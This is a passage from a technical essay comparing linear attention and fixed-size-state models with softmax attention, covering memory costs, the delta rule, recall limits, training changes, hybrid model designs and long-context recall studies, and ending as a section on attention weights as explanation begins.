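If keys and values have 64 entries each, softmax attention stores 128 numbers per token in each head. After 100,000 tokens, that makes 12.8 million numbers per head. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads would store about 13 billion numbers for a single text, or 26 gigabytes at two bytes each. Many current models share keys and values between heads, which makes the total several times smaller, but it still grows with every token. Attention also requires comparing queries with keys, and in training the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

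The fixed-size state in linear attention is a table with one row per key entry and one column per value entry. If keys and values have 64 entries each, the table holds 4,096 numbers per head, as many as softmax attention stores after 32 tokens. Neither the table's size nor the work per token grows as the text gets longer.

### From softmax attention to a running sum

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, derived this state from attention itself.

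1. Write attention as a weighted average, where the function sim measures how well a query matches a key: outputᵢ = Σⱼ sim(qᵢ, kⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ sim(qᵢ, kⱼ). With sim(q, k) = exp(q · k / √dₖ), this is softmax attention.
2. Replace the exponential with a plain dot product, sim(q, k) = φ(q) · φ(k), where φ is a function that turns a vector into one with only positive entries.
3. Regroup the product. Every term above the fraction line now contains φ(qᵢ) as a factor, so it can move outside the sum: φ(qᵢ)ᵀ (Σⱼ φ(kⱼ) vⱼᵀ).
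4. The sum in brackets no longer contains a query. The model can therefore keep it as a running total, add one term per token and use it for every later query.

Without φ and the division, which Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, also leave out for simplicity, the result is

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

outputₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ = Σᵢ (qₜ · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here kₜvₜᵀ is the table of products of each key entry with each value entry. The second line shows that reading the state with a query gives each earlier value a weight of qₜ · kᵢ. These weights still depend on the text, as in softmax attention, but the model never computes them one by one.

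Linear attention computes something different from softmax attention, though, because φ would need infinitely many entries to reproduce the exponential exactly. Katharopoulos and colleagues used a φ that adds 1 to positive entries of its input and takes the exponential of negative ones. They reported results similar to softmax attention on image generation and speech recognition, but didn't test it on written text. They also reported up to 4,000 times faster generation on very long sequences.

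The update also removes the main reason recurrent networks trained slowly. An LSTM has to process a text in order because it passes its old state through a nonlinear function at every step. A running sum has no such function, so the hardware can add up separate stretches of a training text at the same time and then combine the totals.

### Interference, forgetting and correction

A state that only adds new entries to old ones will mix them. Suppose each value is a single number, and the model stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and then 2 under the key (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. The state is 5 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.2, 1.6). Reading it with the key (1, 0) returns 6.2 instead of 5, and reading it with (0.6, 0.8) returns 5.0 instead of 2. Restoring the division from step 1 gives 3.9 and 3.1, which lie between the stored values but are still wrong.

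Perpendicular keys don't interfere with each other, because their dot product is 0. But only two keys can be mutually perpendicular in two dimensions, and only 64 in 64 dimensions. A long text has far more tokens than that.

Newer designs change the update to limit the damage. A forget gate multiplies the old state by a number αₜ between 0 and 1 before adding the new term:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

The model computes the gate αₜ from the current token, so it can learn to clear the state when the subject changes. The gate also keeps the numbers in the state from growing without limit. But it shrinks everything in the state by the same factor, and small losses compound. A constant gate of 0.99 leaves 37 percent of an item after 100 tokens and about 0.004 percent after 1,000.

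The delta rule is more selective. Before storing a value, the model reads what the state already returns for the new key, and then stores only the difference:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ

The step size βₜ sets how much of the difference to correct. In the example, the state after the first item is (5, 0), which returns 3 for the key (0.6, 0.8). The value should be 2, so the difference is −1. With a step size of 1, the new state is (5, 0) − (0.6, 0.8) = (4.4, −0.8).

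| Method | Read with (1, 0) | Read with (0.6, 0.8) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct values | 5 | 2 |
| Adding only | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Forget gate of 0.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Delta rule, step size 1 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Softmax attention, scores of 10 and 6 | 4.95 | 2.05 |

The delta rule returns the newest item exactly but introduces a small error into the older one. Supporters of softmax attention would point to the last row. Softmax attention keeps the two items separate and can give almost all the weight to the better match, here by scaling the dot products from 1 and 0.6 to 10 and 6. A fixed-size state has already mixed the items by the time the query arrives.

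Mamba-2 uses a forget gate with one number per head, and Gated DeltaNet combines such a gate with the delta rule. Kimi Delta Attention gives each key entry its own forgetting rate, so the model can keep some parts of the state while clearing others. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that Kimi Delta Attention still uses a single number for its step size and becomes Gated DeltaNet if all the forgetting rates are equal.

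Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, built a model around Kimi Delta Attention with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for any one token. According to *KDA Attention*, documentation from the Frankenstein Transformer software project, the model beat a full-attention version on every task its developers tried. It also used up to 75 percent less memory for keys and values and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. But the model keeps some full-attention layers, so its results can't show that a fixed-size state is enough by itself.

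### Fixed-size states on ordinary text

Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a softmax model and four linear-attention models with no softmax layers, each with about 340 million parameters, on the same 15 billion tokens of educational web pages. They measured the loss on about 16 million new tokens. They also calculated it separately for the 1.7 percent of tokens that completed a rare word pair from earlier in the same text, where a model could look up the answer.

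On all the other tokens, the softmax model had a loss of 2.39. The linear models ranged from 0.04 worse to 0.02 better, and the best was Kimi Delta Attention. A difference of 0.04 in loss corresponds to about 4 percent in perplexity. So on 98.3 percent of tokens, the linear models' summary of the context did about as well as softmax attention's full record. Supporters of softmax attention point to the remaining 1.7 percent, where all four linear models did clearly worse.

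Another way to test the idea is to convert a trained transformer. In *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced softmax attention layers in two models of about 3 billion parameters with linear attention, then trained the converted models to imitate the originals. With only one softmax layer left, the converted models scored almost as well as the originals on commonsense questions.

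This result is weaker than it looks, because the same group also made a version of one model whose layers could each look back only 16 tokens, and that version did well on those questions too. Such questions are short and depend mostly on what a model learned in training, so they hardly test its use of context. On tests of recall from long texts, scores rose steadily with the number of softmax layers.

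### Replacing attention weights with averages

Linear attention still weights earlier tokens according to the text. Several researchers went further and used the same mixing pattern for every text. FNet, a design from 2021, mixed tokens with a Fourier transform, a fixed formula with nothing to learn. Some versions of Synthesizer, from the same period, used a random or learned pattern that did not depend on the text. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* that these designs remained competitive on certain benchmarks.

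Those networks learned with their fixed patterns from the start. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested how much models trained with normal attention relied on it. They used two sizes each of BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. In every head, they replaced the attention weights it would have computed for each text with its average weights over many texts. They left the rest of the model unchanged and trained a small classifier on its vectors for each of six tasks.

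Replacing all the weights lowered scores by 8 percent on average. Replacing half of them, starting with the heads whose own weights seemed to matter least, made little difference in most cases. A possible reason is that in about 90 percent of the averages, each token gave most of its weight to itself or its neighbours, which a fixed pattern can do as well.

The results for the smaller RoBERTa include a version in which the attention heads contributed nothing, so no information passed between tokens inside the model. The scores are on different scales, but 1 is a perfect score on all of them.

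| Task | Normal attention | Averaged weights | No attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Is the review positive? | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Which words are names? | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| What part of speech is each word? | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

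The last column makes the average drop of 8 percent much less impressive, because some of these tasks hardly need attention and replacing it can't lower their scores much. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention adds 0.12 to the score, and the averaged weights recover only 0.03 of that. In finding names, they recover 0.32 of 0.35, presumably because the words right next to a name are the most useful ones. Fixed patterns can supply those neighbouring words, but not whichever distant word matters in a particular sentence.

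Hassid and colleagues reported two more results that favour attention. Models that started out better lost more performance without input-dependent weights, which suggests that good models use those weights more. Performance also fell more on predicting hidden words than on the six tasks, with the logarithm of perplexity rising by 1 to 1.5. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity became about 2.7 to 4.5 times as high.

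Hassid and colleagues thought the models might be too specialized in predicting hidden words to adapt. In support, they noted that ELECTRA, which was trained on a different task, lost only 0.44. But ELECTRA started out much worse at predicting hidden words, so its performance had less room to fall.

### Training with fixed patterns from the start

Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, pointed out that most earlier work on fixed mixing used encoders such as BERT, which don't generate text. They trained left-to-right models with 500 million parameters on up to 15 billion tokens. In one version, every layer used patterns computed from the same sample text, whatever the input was. In another, the patterns came from random vectors. The models could still learn how to use the patterns, and the values still came from the actual text.

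The table gives the average accuracy on seven question sets, where guessing gets 39.9 percent, and the perplexity on Wikipedia articles. The last column is the accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the final word of a passage from all the text before it.

| Model | Questions | Perplexity | Final word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax attention | 51.9 | 38.1 | 22.9 |
| Linear attention | 50.2 | 47.9 | 18.5 |
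| Patterns from a sample text | 50.0 | 79.1 | 1.4 |
| Patterns from random vectors | 48.0 | 84.8 | 1.3 |
| No mixing between tokens | 40.0 | 993.5 | 0.0 |
| Sample-text patterns in every other layer | 52.6 | 38.5 | 20.3 |

Fixed patterns barely lowered accuracy on the questions, but the softmax model scored only 12 points above guessing, so there was little room for a difference. With fixed patterns, perplexity doubled and accuracy on the final word fell sharply. Linear attention, which in this experiment approximated the exponential with a short polynomial, kept most of the softmax model's accuracy on the final word. These results are good evidence for linear attention, but they give little support to fixed patterns, which ignore the text when setting the weights.

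Most of the damage disappeared when only every other layer used fixed patterns. Apparently a model doesn't need input-dependent weights in every layer, as long as enough layers have them. Xue and colleagues also tried random-vector patterns with softmax attention in only the last layer, or only the first and last. The question scores held up, but accuracy on the final word fell to zero.

In one model, Dong and colleagues left the query and key matrices at their random starting values and trained everything else. The attention weights still depended on the text, because the model multiplied those matrices by vectors that came from the text. In another model, the mixing pattern itself was random and stayed the same for every input. The perplexities in the table are converted from the logarithms that Dong and colleagues reported, and the other figures are percentages of correct answers.

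| Task | Standard | Random query and key matrices | Fixed random pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 95.8 | 97.4 | 96.2 |
| Judging whether a review is positive | 90.6 | 90.9 | 92.6 |
| Finding the value paired with a key | 100 | 97.0 | 11.2 |
| Following a chain of lookups | 99.99 | 96.7 | 48.6 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia | 16 | 22 | 42 |
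| Perplexity on educational web pages | 21 | 24 | 59 |

The fixed pattern did well on tasks that don't require finding something in an unpredictable place. In the addition task, the digits that belong together are always the same distance apart, and in the review task, the tone depends largely on which words the review contains. But to find the value paired with a key, the model has to look in a different place each time, and accuracy fell to 11 percent with up to 30 pairs.

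The model with random query and key matrices also formed an induction head. Dong and colleagues proved that a single layer of this kind, given enough heads, can approximate any continuous function of the preceding text within a bounded range of inputs. These results suggest that training the query and key matrices matters less than one might expect. The model still computed its attention weights from the text, unlike the one with the fixed pattern, so the results don't count against computing them that way.

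### Freezing only the steadiest heads

Rather than fix every pattern, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, looked for the heads that could do without their own weights. They trained a model of 124 million parameters normally for half of its training, then measured how much each head's weights varied from text to text. They froze the quarter that varied least, 36 of 144 heads, at their average patterns and continued training. The frozen weight between tokens i and j is proportional to

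exp(a(j) + r(i − j))

where a(j) is a preference for certain positions in the text, such as its beginning, and r(i − j) is a preference for certain distances. Neither depends on the words.

Freezing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 0.77 percent, and freezing half raised it by 2.5 percent. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the increases were 0.51 and 2.0 percent. Freezing a quarter raised perplexity nearly twice as much when the same number of heads was chosen at random in each layer, so the steady heads were easier to replace. The increase from freezing a quarter also shrank with longer texts, from 0.77 percent at about 4,000 tokens to 0.45 percent at 16,000.

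Freezing a quarter of the heads at any point between 25 and 60 percent of the way through training made the model about 0.7 percent worse, but freezing them at the end made it 8.2 percent worse. The fully trained model evidently did use the small variations in these heads. When training continued after the freeze, the rest of the network could make up for losing those variations, and three quarters of the heads were still computing weights from the text.

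Some heads may also contribute so little that a model can do without them. Removing a quarter of the larger model's heads, chosen by a different method, gave a perplexity of 12.53, compared with 12.51 for freezing and 12.45 for normal attention.

Freezing a quarter of the heads in the larger model shortened each training update by only 6.4 percent. A frozen head no longer compares queries with keys, but it still combines the values of all earlier tokens, and that work grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention avoids this quadratic growth by not keeping each token's value separate.

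Freezing heads sometimes improved lookups. Li and colleagues trained versions of the small model to find values in texts with eight key-value pairs, then tested them on texts with 64. The version with frozen heads got 54 percent right, while the version with normal attention and two versions with heads removed got 26 to 29 percent. Freezing heads in a model that had already learned the task did not give a consistent advantage.

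## Recalling exact details from earlier text

Models with a fixed-size state do about as well as softmax attention on most tokens, but worse on associative recall, which means using a cue to retrieve something that appeared with it earlier in the text. In an example from Lindqvist and Orvieto, a text states that Maya left her notebook in the kitchen, and the model must later give the notebook's location. A linear-attention model can answer only if its state still holds that detail.

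### A limit that follows from counting

In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved a limit on copying, the task of reading a text and then writing it out again. The limit applies to every model with a fixed-size state.

1. A state of b bits can take at most 2ᵇ different values.
2. Once the model has read the text, everything it knows about that text is in the state. Each value of the state therefore leads to one particular copy, and the model can copy at most 2ᵇ texts correctly.
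3. A vocabulary of D tokens allows Dᴸ different texts of length L.
4. If all of these texts are equally likely, the model copies a text correctly with a probability of at most 2ᵇ / Dᴸ.

A state of 1,024 numbers with 16 bits each holds 16,384 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 4,096 carries 12 bits, so the state can store at most 1,365 tokens. With one more token, there are 256 times as many possible texts as states, so the model can correctly copy at most one random text in 256. Each further token divides this limit by 4,096. Changing the update rule, training longer or adding parameters can't raise the limit unless the state also grows.

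The limit is loose for realistic models, though. Each layer of Lindqvist and Orvieto's language models has a state of 131,072 numbers. At 16 bits per number, one layer could in principle hold about 140,000 random tokens from the models' vocabulary of 32,000, but the models trained on only 4,096 tokens at a time. Ordinary text is also easier to compress than random tokens. So the counting argument shows that for any given state, some texts are too long to store, but it can't explain a failure on a text of a few thousand tokens. Jelassi and colleagues also pointed out that a model whose state is large enough for a text may still not learn to store it.

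They also proved that a transformer with two layers can copy very long texts. It finds the earlier occurrence of the last n tokens and writes the token that followed it, like an induction head that matches several tokens instead of one. This method fails only if the same n tokens occur twice in the text. In a random text of L tokens, drawn from D possible tokens, the probability of that is below L²/Dⁿ. For 300 random letters and n = 5, it is less than 1 percent. The network only has to grow with the logarithm of the text's length, but the stored keys and values grow with the length.

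### Copying and looking things up in practice

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba, the predecessor of Mamba-2, to copy strings of random letters. Each model had about 160 million parameters. On strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba to learn the task. In another run, they trained all the models to copy strings of up to 50 letters and then tested them on longer ones. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero as soon as the strings were slightly longer than that. The transformers' accuracy fell more gradually, and one with a position encoding designed for this task copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

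A lack of capacity can't explain Mamba's failure here, because three hundred random letters carry about 1,400 bits, which would fit into fewer than a hundred 16-bit numbers.

The order of the text and the question matters a great deal for models with fixed-size states. In a lookup task, models had to find a short sequence in a string and give the tokens that followed it. Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those it had trained on when the sequence came after the string. When the sequence came first, it did perfectly on longer strings too, and better than some of the transformers. A model that already has the question can ignore everything that doesn't match, so its state doesn't have to hold much. But in most uses of a language model, the model can't know in advance which detail will matter.

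Jelassi and colleagues found the same weakness in models trained on ordinary text. They compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same data, at sizes from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The Mamba models had slightly lower perplexity at each size. But when the models had to find one person's number in a made-up phone book in the prompt, the smallest Pythia beat the largest Mamba once the book had 70 or more entries. The largest models of the two families did about equally well on questions about a short paragraph, but Mamba got worse faster as the paragraph got longer.

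### Which tokens show the gap

Lindqvist and Orvieto's token counts offer a good explanation of how a model can have better perplexity and still fail to look up a phone number. On tokens that complete a rare word pair from earlier in the same text, their four linear-attention models had a loss 0.12 to 0.22 nats (units of loss based on the natural logarithm) higher than the softmax model's, which corresponds to a perplexity 13 to 25 percent higher.

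Only 1.7 percent of tokens are of this kind, so even a deficit of 0.22 on them adds less than 0.004 to the average loss. The difference is hardly noticeable when comparing the models by overall perplexity.

The deficit also depends on distance and on the cue. The table gives the softmax model's loss and the range of the four linear models' differences from it. The last two rows cover the second appearance of rare tokens, split by whether the preceding token is the same as the first time.

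| Tokens | Softmax loss | Linear models' difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All tokens except repeated rare pairs | 2.39 | −0.02 to +0.04 |
| Repeated rare pair, up to 511 tokens back | 0.77 | +0.07 to +0.15 |
| Repeated rare pair, 512 or more tokens back | 1.45 | +0.33 to +0.56 |
| Repeated rare token, new preceding token, 512 or more back | 5.36 | +0.02 to +0.20 |
| Repeated rare token, same preceding token, 512 or more back | 2.41 | +0.52 to +0.85 |

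The softmax model has a large advantage when the text repeats the exact cue, which is what an induction head needs, but only a small one when a rare word comes up again in a new phrase.

Lindqvist and Orvieto checked this with questions about documents. The usual prompt for these data sets asks for a piece of information or rephrases a question as an unfinished sentence, such as "The singer who played the Goblin King Jareth in the film 'Labyrinth' was". They replaced it with the four words right before the answer in the document, in this case "Goblin King (played by". The table shows the percentage of correct answers for softmax attention and for Kimi Delta Attention, the best of the linear models overall. The data sets are listed in order of typical length.

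| Data set | Tokens | Softmax, usual prompt | Kimi Delta, usual prompt | Softmax, exact words | Kimi Delta, exact words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 309 | 19.7 | 22.0 | 67.8 | 57.5 |
| TriviaQA | 346 | 44.0 | 42.7 | 83.6 | 69.8 |
| SWDE | 1,302 | 54.8 | 29.6 | 65.6 | 36.1 |
| Natural Questions | 1,832 | 23.4 | 15.3 | 49.4 | 19.1 |
| FDA | 2,271 | 52.7 | 9.5 | 70.2 | 10.5 |

With the usual prompts, the two models look equally good on the two data sets with short documents. The exact words help both models but help the softmax model more, which reveals a difference between them. Given only the four words without the document, neither model got more than 7.2 percent right, so the scores do reflect use of the text. The softmax model's lead with exact words grows with document length, from 10 points on DROP to 60 on FDA. The data sets differ in other ways too, but this trend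 fits the losses in the previous table, where the gap was several times larger at long distances.

### How much a state can hold

Lindqvist and Orvieto tested the obvious explanation for these results, that the state is full, by training small models only on recall. Each text listed random key-value pairs and then repeated some of the keys, and the model had to supply their values. The pairs were new every time, so memorizing the training data didn't help.

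A state of 1,024 entries returned about 32 pairs correctly, or one pair per 32 entries. The ratio was about the same for states a quarter of that size and four times that size. Varying the number of parameters from 0.27 million to 4.4 million at a fixed state size had comparatively little effect. Quadrupling the vocabulary changed the ratio to one pair per 36 entries. Accuracy declined smoothly as the number of pairs grew, as one would expect if the pairs interfere with each other. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) reports a similar dependence on state and vocabulary size for Mamba. Its derivation draws on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which implies that a space can hold many more nearly perpendicular vectors than it has dimensions.

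Copying random tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096 gave a similar ratio, about one correct token per 30 numbers in the state. A state of 1,024 numbers therefore yields about 34 correct tokens, though it could hold up to 1,365 if the code used every bit. Linear attention adds up products of keys and values, which uses the bits much less efficiently.

Even at this low efficiency of one pair per 36 entries, a single layer of the language models, with its full-size state, should be able to return about 3,600 pairs. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers on texts of about 16,000 tokens containing 4,096 pairs. A layer with the delta rule returned 3,442 of them, and one with plain linear attention returned 3,018.

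Language models with 20 such layers fell far short of this after ordinary training. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave the models a passage twice and measured how well they predicted the second copy, supplying the correct preceding tokens at each step. For passages of 2,048 tokens, the softmax model got 95.4 percent of tokens right and the delta-rule model 56 percent. At 4,096 tokens, the delta-rule model barely beat the 50 percent it could guess without having seen the passage before. After further training on copying, the same model, with the same state size, got 99.8 percent right.

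With this recall, the model's accuracy on text it had not already read fell from 49.4 to 22.4 percent. But the recall shows that the memory was available and that ordinary training had left it unused.

Results for Kimi Delta Attention also suggest that capacity is not the main obstacle. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers with the same state size to copy 4,096 random tokens. Plain linear attention got 91.4 percent right, while Kimi Delta Attention, the most successful design on ordinary text, did worst at 48.5 percent. It had learned forgetting rates so high that 44 percent of the key entries lost at least half their content within a single token.

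### Training a model to recall

If recall helps predict only 1.7 percent of tokens, training does little to teach it. Lindqvist and Orvieto therefore changed the training in two ways, without changing the models or the number of tokens.

One change was to copy short stretches of text, 64 tokens long on average, and insert them again later in the same context, until copies made up about 10 percent of the text. The other was to give more weight to predictions that benefit from distant text. For each token, they compared the model's probability for the correct token given the full context, p_full, with its probability given a window of at most 512 tokens, p_short. The weight of the token in the training loss was

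w = min(p_full / p_short, 5) if p_full / p_short > e, and 1 otherwise

where e is about 2.72. (Tokens near the start of a window always had a weight of 1.) If the distant text raises the probability of the right word from 0.1 to 0.4, the token counts four times as much as usual. If it raises it only to 0.2, the weight stays at 1. The method can't help with a cue that the model doesn't yet use at all, since the two probabilities are then the same.

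Both changes were applied during the last fifth of training. On average, the four linear models gained 18.5 percentage points at extracting facts from documents and 5.2 points at answering questions, but their average perplexity on two tests of ordinary text rose by 2.0.

The softmax model also improves with the new training, and it stays ahead of the linear models on repeated word pairs over long distances. Lindqvist and Orvieto conclude that the changes close this gap, but that is true only in comparison with a softmax model that had the standard training. The table gives each linear model's extra loss on rare pairs that first occurred at least 512 tokens back.

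| Model | Standard training for both | Changed training against standard softmax | Changed training for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeltaNet | 0.46 | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| Gated Linear Attention | 0.56 | −0.03 | 0.34 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.39 | −0.09 | 0.28 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 0.33 | −0.15 | 0.22 |

With equal training, the gap shrinks by 29 to 40 percent. A Kimi Delta model trained with both changes from the start reached 48.9 percent on extracting facts, close to the standard softmax model's 52.1 percent. The softmax model with both changes in the last fifth of its training reached 65.4 percent.

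### From capacity to training

I think these results should shift the debate from memory size to training, at least for texts of a few thousand tokens. Fixed-size states are large enough for texts of that length, so their supporters can fairly say that the problem lies in training. Supporters of softmax attention can reply that their model learned recall from the same ordinary text without extra incentives. An architecture that needs such incentives to learn something useful is at a disadvantage, even if it eventually learns it.

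It's unclear how this carries over to larger models. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained their models on 15 billion tokens. According to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, the developers of MiniMax M2, a large open model, report using 29.2 trillion. With almost 2,000 times as much text, a linear model may have enough examples to learn recall even if few tokens require it. But Jelassi and colleagues, who tested models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, saw no sign that larger size alone would fix the problem.

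A state that holds 3,600 pairs has ample room for a text of 4,096 tokens, but it still holds only 3,600 when the text has a million. Capacity could then become the limit again, unless the model is good at selecting what to keep.

Better prediction of single tokens also doesn't guarantee a correct full answer. The Kimi Delta model with the changed training throughout was tested on finding a number hidden in natural text, known as a needle-in-a-haystack test. It got 99 percent right with 2,000 tokens of text, 40 percent with 4,000 and 97 percent with 8,000. This pattern doesn't fit a memory that simply fills up, because accuracy recovered when the text got longer. On two harder tests with several keys, the linear models almost never answered correctly, while softmax models reached up to 99 percent on one and 62 percent on the other when the prompt repeated the exact preceding words.

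### What developers chose

Many developers have combined the two designs in hybrid models. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) gives the layer counts of two recent families, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and IBM's Granite 4.0-H. The table adds MiniMax M2 for comparison.

| Model | Layers with a fixed-size state | Softmax layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24, Gated DeltaNet | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48, Gated DeltaNet | 16 |
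| Granite 4.0-H, 1B and 7B | 36, Mamba-2 | 4 |
| MiniMax M2 | none | 62 |

A hybrid model with one softmax layer in four stores a quarter as many keys and values as a full-attention model with the same heads and number of layers, and one with four softmax layers in 40 stores a tenth. This storage still grows with the length of the text. The softmax layers do the lookup, though Zeng and colleagues found that the linear layers help build the query for it.

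A few softmax layers evidently restore much of the recall, but it is less certain how many a model needs. Li and colleagues tested this by converting trained transformers into hybrids and scoring them on RULER, a set of long-text recall tasks. The score of a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 0.94 to 0.86 when only a quarter of its layers kept softmax attention, and to 0.91 when a third did. The score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 0.87 to 0.54 with a quarter and to 0.70 with a third. The larger model's much smaller loss is encouraging for hybrids, though both models had started as pure transformers. Spacing the softmax layers evenly gave worse results than keeping those that did most to bring the converted model's predictions close to the original's.

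Other hybrids include Kimi Linear and Nvidia's Nemotron-H. Some open models, such as Google's Gemma 4 and Olmo 3, use a different mixture, in which some layers apply softmax attention only to a window of recent tokens. Developers of the leading closed models mostly don't publish these details, so outsiders can't tell which design is most common among leading models.

The Chinese developer MiniMax mixed linear and softmax layers in its earlier model MiniMax-01, but returned to using softmax attention throughout in M2, from October 2025. Sun, the head of M2's pretraining, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* In the version that MiniMax (2025) published on Hugging Face, the company concluded that linear and sparse attention were not yet clearly better than full attention in an industrial system.

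The problems apparently extended beyond recall. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that MiniMax tested mixtures of full attention with linear or windowed attention and found serious weaknesses in reasoning at larger scale. The mixtures did especially badly at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining clues from different places in a long document. This is plausible because each step may need its own lookup, and the mixtures have fewer chances to look back at earlier text.

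It's also one company's experience with its own designs and software. Zhang and colleagues published Kimi Linear in the same month and reported that their hybrid beat full attention. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the linear layers, training and tests all differed, but it's hard to draw a general lesson from either.

MiniMax changed the design again for M2's successor, M3, which it announced with sparse attention and support for texts of up to a million tokens. In sparse attention, each query draws on a selection of the earlier tokens instead of all of them. MiniMax claims in the model's documentation that at this length M3 needs a twentieth of M2's computation per token and generates text 15 times as fast, with no loss of quality. The model still looks back at particular tokens rather than a summary of the text, but the selection may leave out a token the model needs.

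### When the text is there but the model doesn't use it

Softmax attention makes every earlier detail available, but the model still has to find the right one, and its success can depend heavily on the prompt. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested their softmax model on TriviaQA documents in which they had replaced the answers with nonsense, such as "Syrup Check" for "David Bowie", so that the model could get the new answer only from the text. Given the same document, the model produced the new answer in 16.4 percent of cases with the usual prompt and in 73.8 percent when prompted with the four words that came before the answer in the text. Part of this gap probably arises because a nonsense answer is an odd reply to a question, but with the real answers the scores were still 44.0 and 83.6 percent.

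A lookup can also go wrong when its cue matches more than one place. Jelassi and colleagues' copying transformer became less accurate when they put the same sequence of five or more tokens into a string twice. A model may also fail on lengths it hasn't trained on. After the extra training on copying, Lindqvist and Orvieto's softmax model copied passages of 4,096 tokens perfectly but got only 3 percent of tokens right at 8,192. The delta-rule model declined gradually and still got 62 percent right at 16,384.

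Researchers noticed early on that large commercial models could fail to recall details from earlier text. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. The models did best when that document came first or last. With 20 documents and the answer in the middle, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than it did with no documents.

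Later tests made the cue harder to match. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) avoids shared wording between question and answer. For example, the text might say that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks who has been to Dresden. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3 percent on short texts to 69.7 percent at 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models lost more than half of their short-text score.

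In *Context Rot* (2025), the database company Chroma tested 18 models, including the GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 families, on simple tasks that stayed the same while the text around them grew. The models became less reliable as the text got longer. Their performance fell faster when the question was less similar to the relevant sentence, and it fell further when the text included similar-looking statements that didn't answer the question. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are out of date, but the tests still show that a long context window doesn't guarantee that a model can use everything in it.

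In June 2026, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues showed in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* that a model can lose recall it already had. They studied hybrids that developers had made by converting trained transformers. They fine-tuned these models on worked solutions to mathematical problems, a common way to improve reasoning, and tested them on finding a hidden fact in texts of up to 256,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for HypeNet-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, at 256,000 tokens, except in the last row, which gives its score on a set of mathematical problems.

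| Test | Before | After reasoning training | After repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easiest recall test | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Harder recall test | 67.2 | 9.4 | 19.6 |
| Hardest recall test | 52.0 | 22.8 | 42.6 |
| Mathematics | 17.6 | 39.8 | 37.6 |

To repair recall, Zhou and colleagues put the original query and key matrices back into the softmax layers and left the other fine-tuned weights unchanged. In a smaller model, restoring the value matrices instead helped recall much less. So the fine-tuned model could still use a detail once it had found it, but its queries no longer matched the right keys.

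Their explanation is that each step of a worked solution depends mostly on the steps just before it. The training signal for the attention scores therefore comes mainly from nearby tokens, and the query and key matrices become tuned to short distances. In a hybrid, this affects the few layers that long-distance recall relies on. Ordinary instruction training didn't cause the same damage, and it raised HypeNet-9B's score on the hardest test from 52.0 to 86.8 percent.

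Reasoning training reduces recall in several models, but the effect depends on the model, the training data and the length of the text. It improved HypeNet-9B's recall on the hardest test at 32,000 tokens, from 53.0 to 98.2 percent, but damaged its recall at 256,000. Training the 5-billion-parameter version on a different set of reasoning examples raised its score on the hardest test even at the greatest length, from 75.2 to 91.4 percent, and the repair lowered it to 79.4. Zhou and colleagues' experiments used converted transformers, and hybrids trained from scratch, such as Qwen3.5, may retain recall better or worse.

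## The case that attention weights do not explain a decision

When a query closely matches the key of an earlier token, that token gets a large attention weight, and people have long read such weights as the reason for a model's output. They usually present the weights as a heat map, which colours words with larger weights more strongly, and conclude that the coloured words led to the model's decision. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues against this reading. It gives the example of a film review that calls the film "a waste of time". The model gave the review a probability of 0.01 of being positive, and the heat map highlights "waste", which a reader could take as the main reason for the low score.

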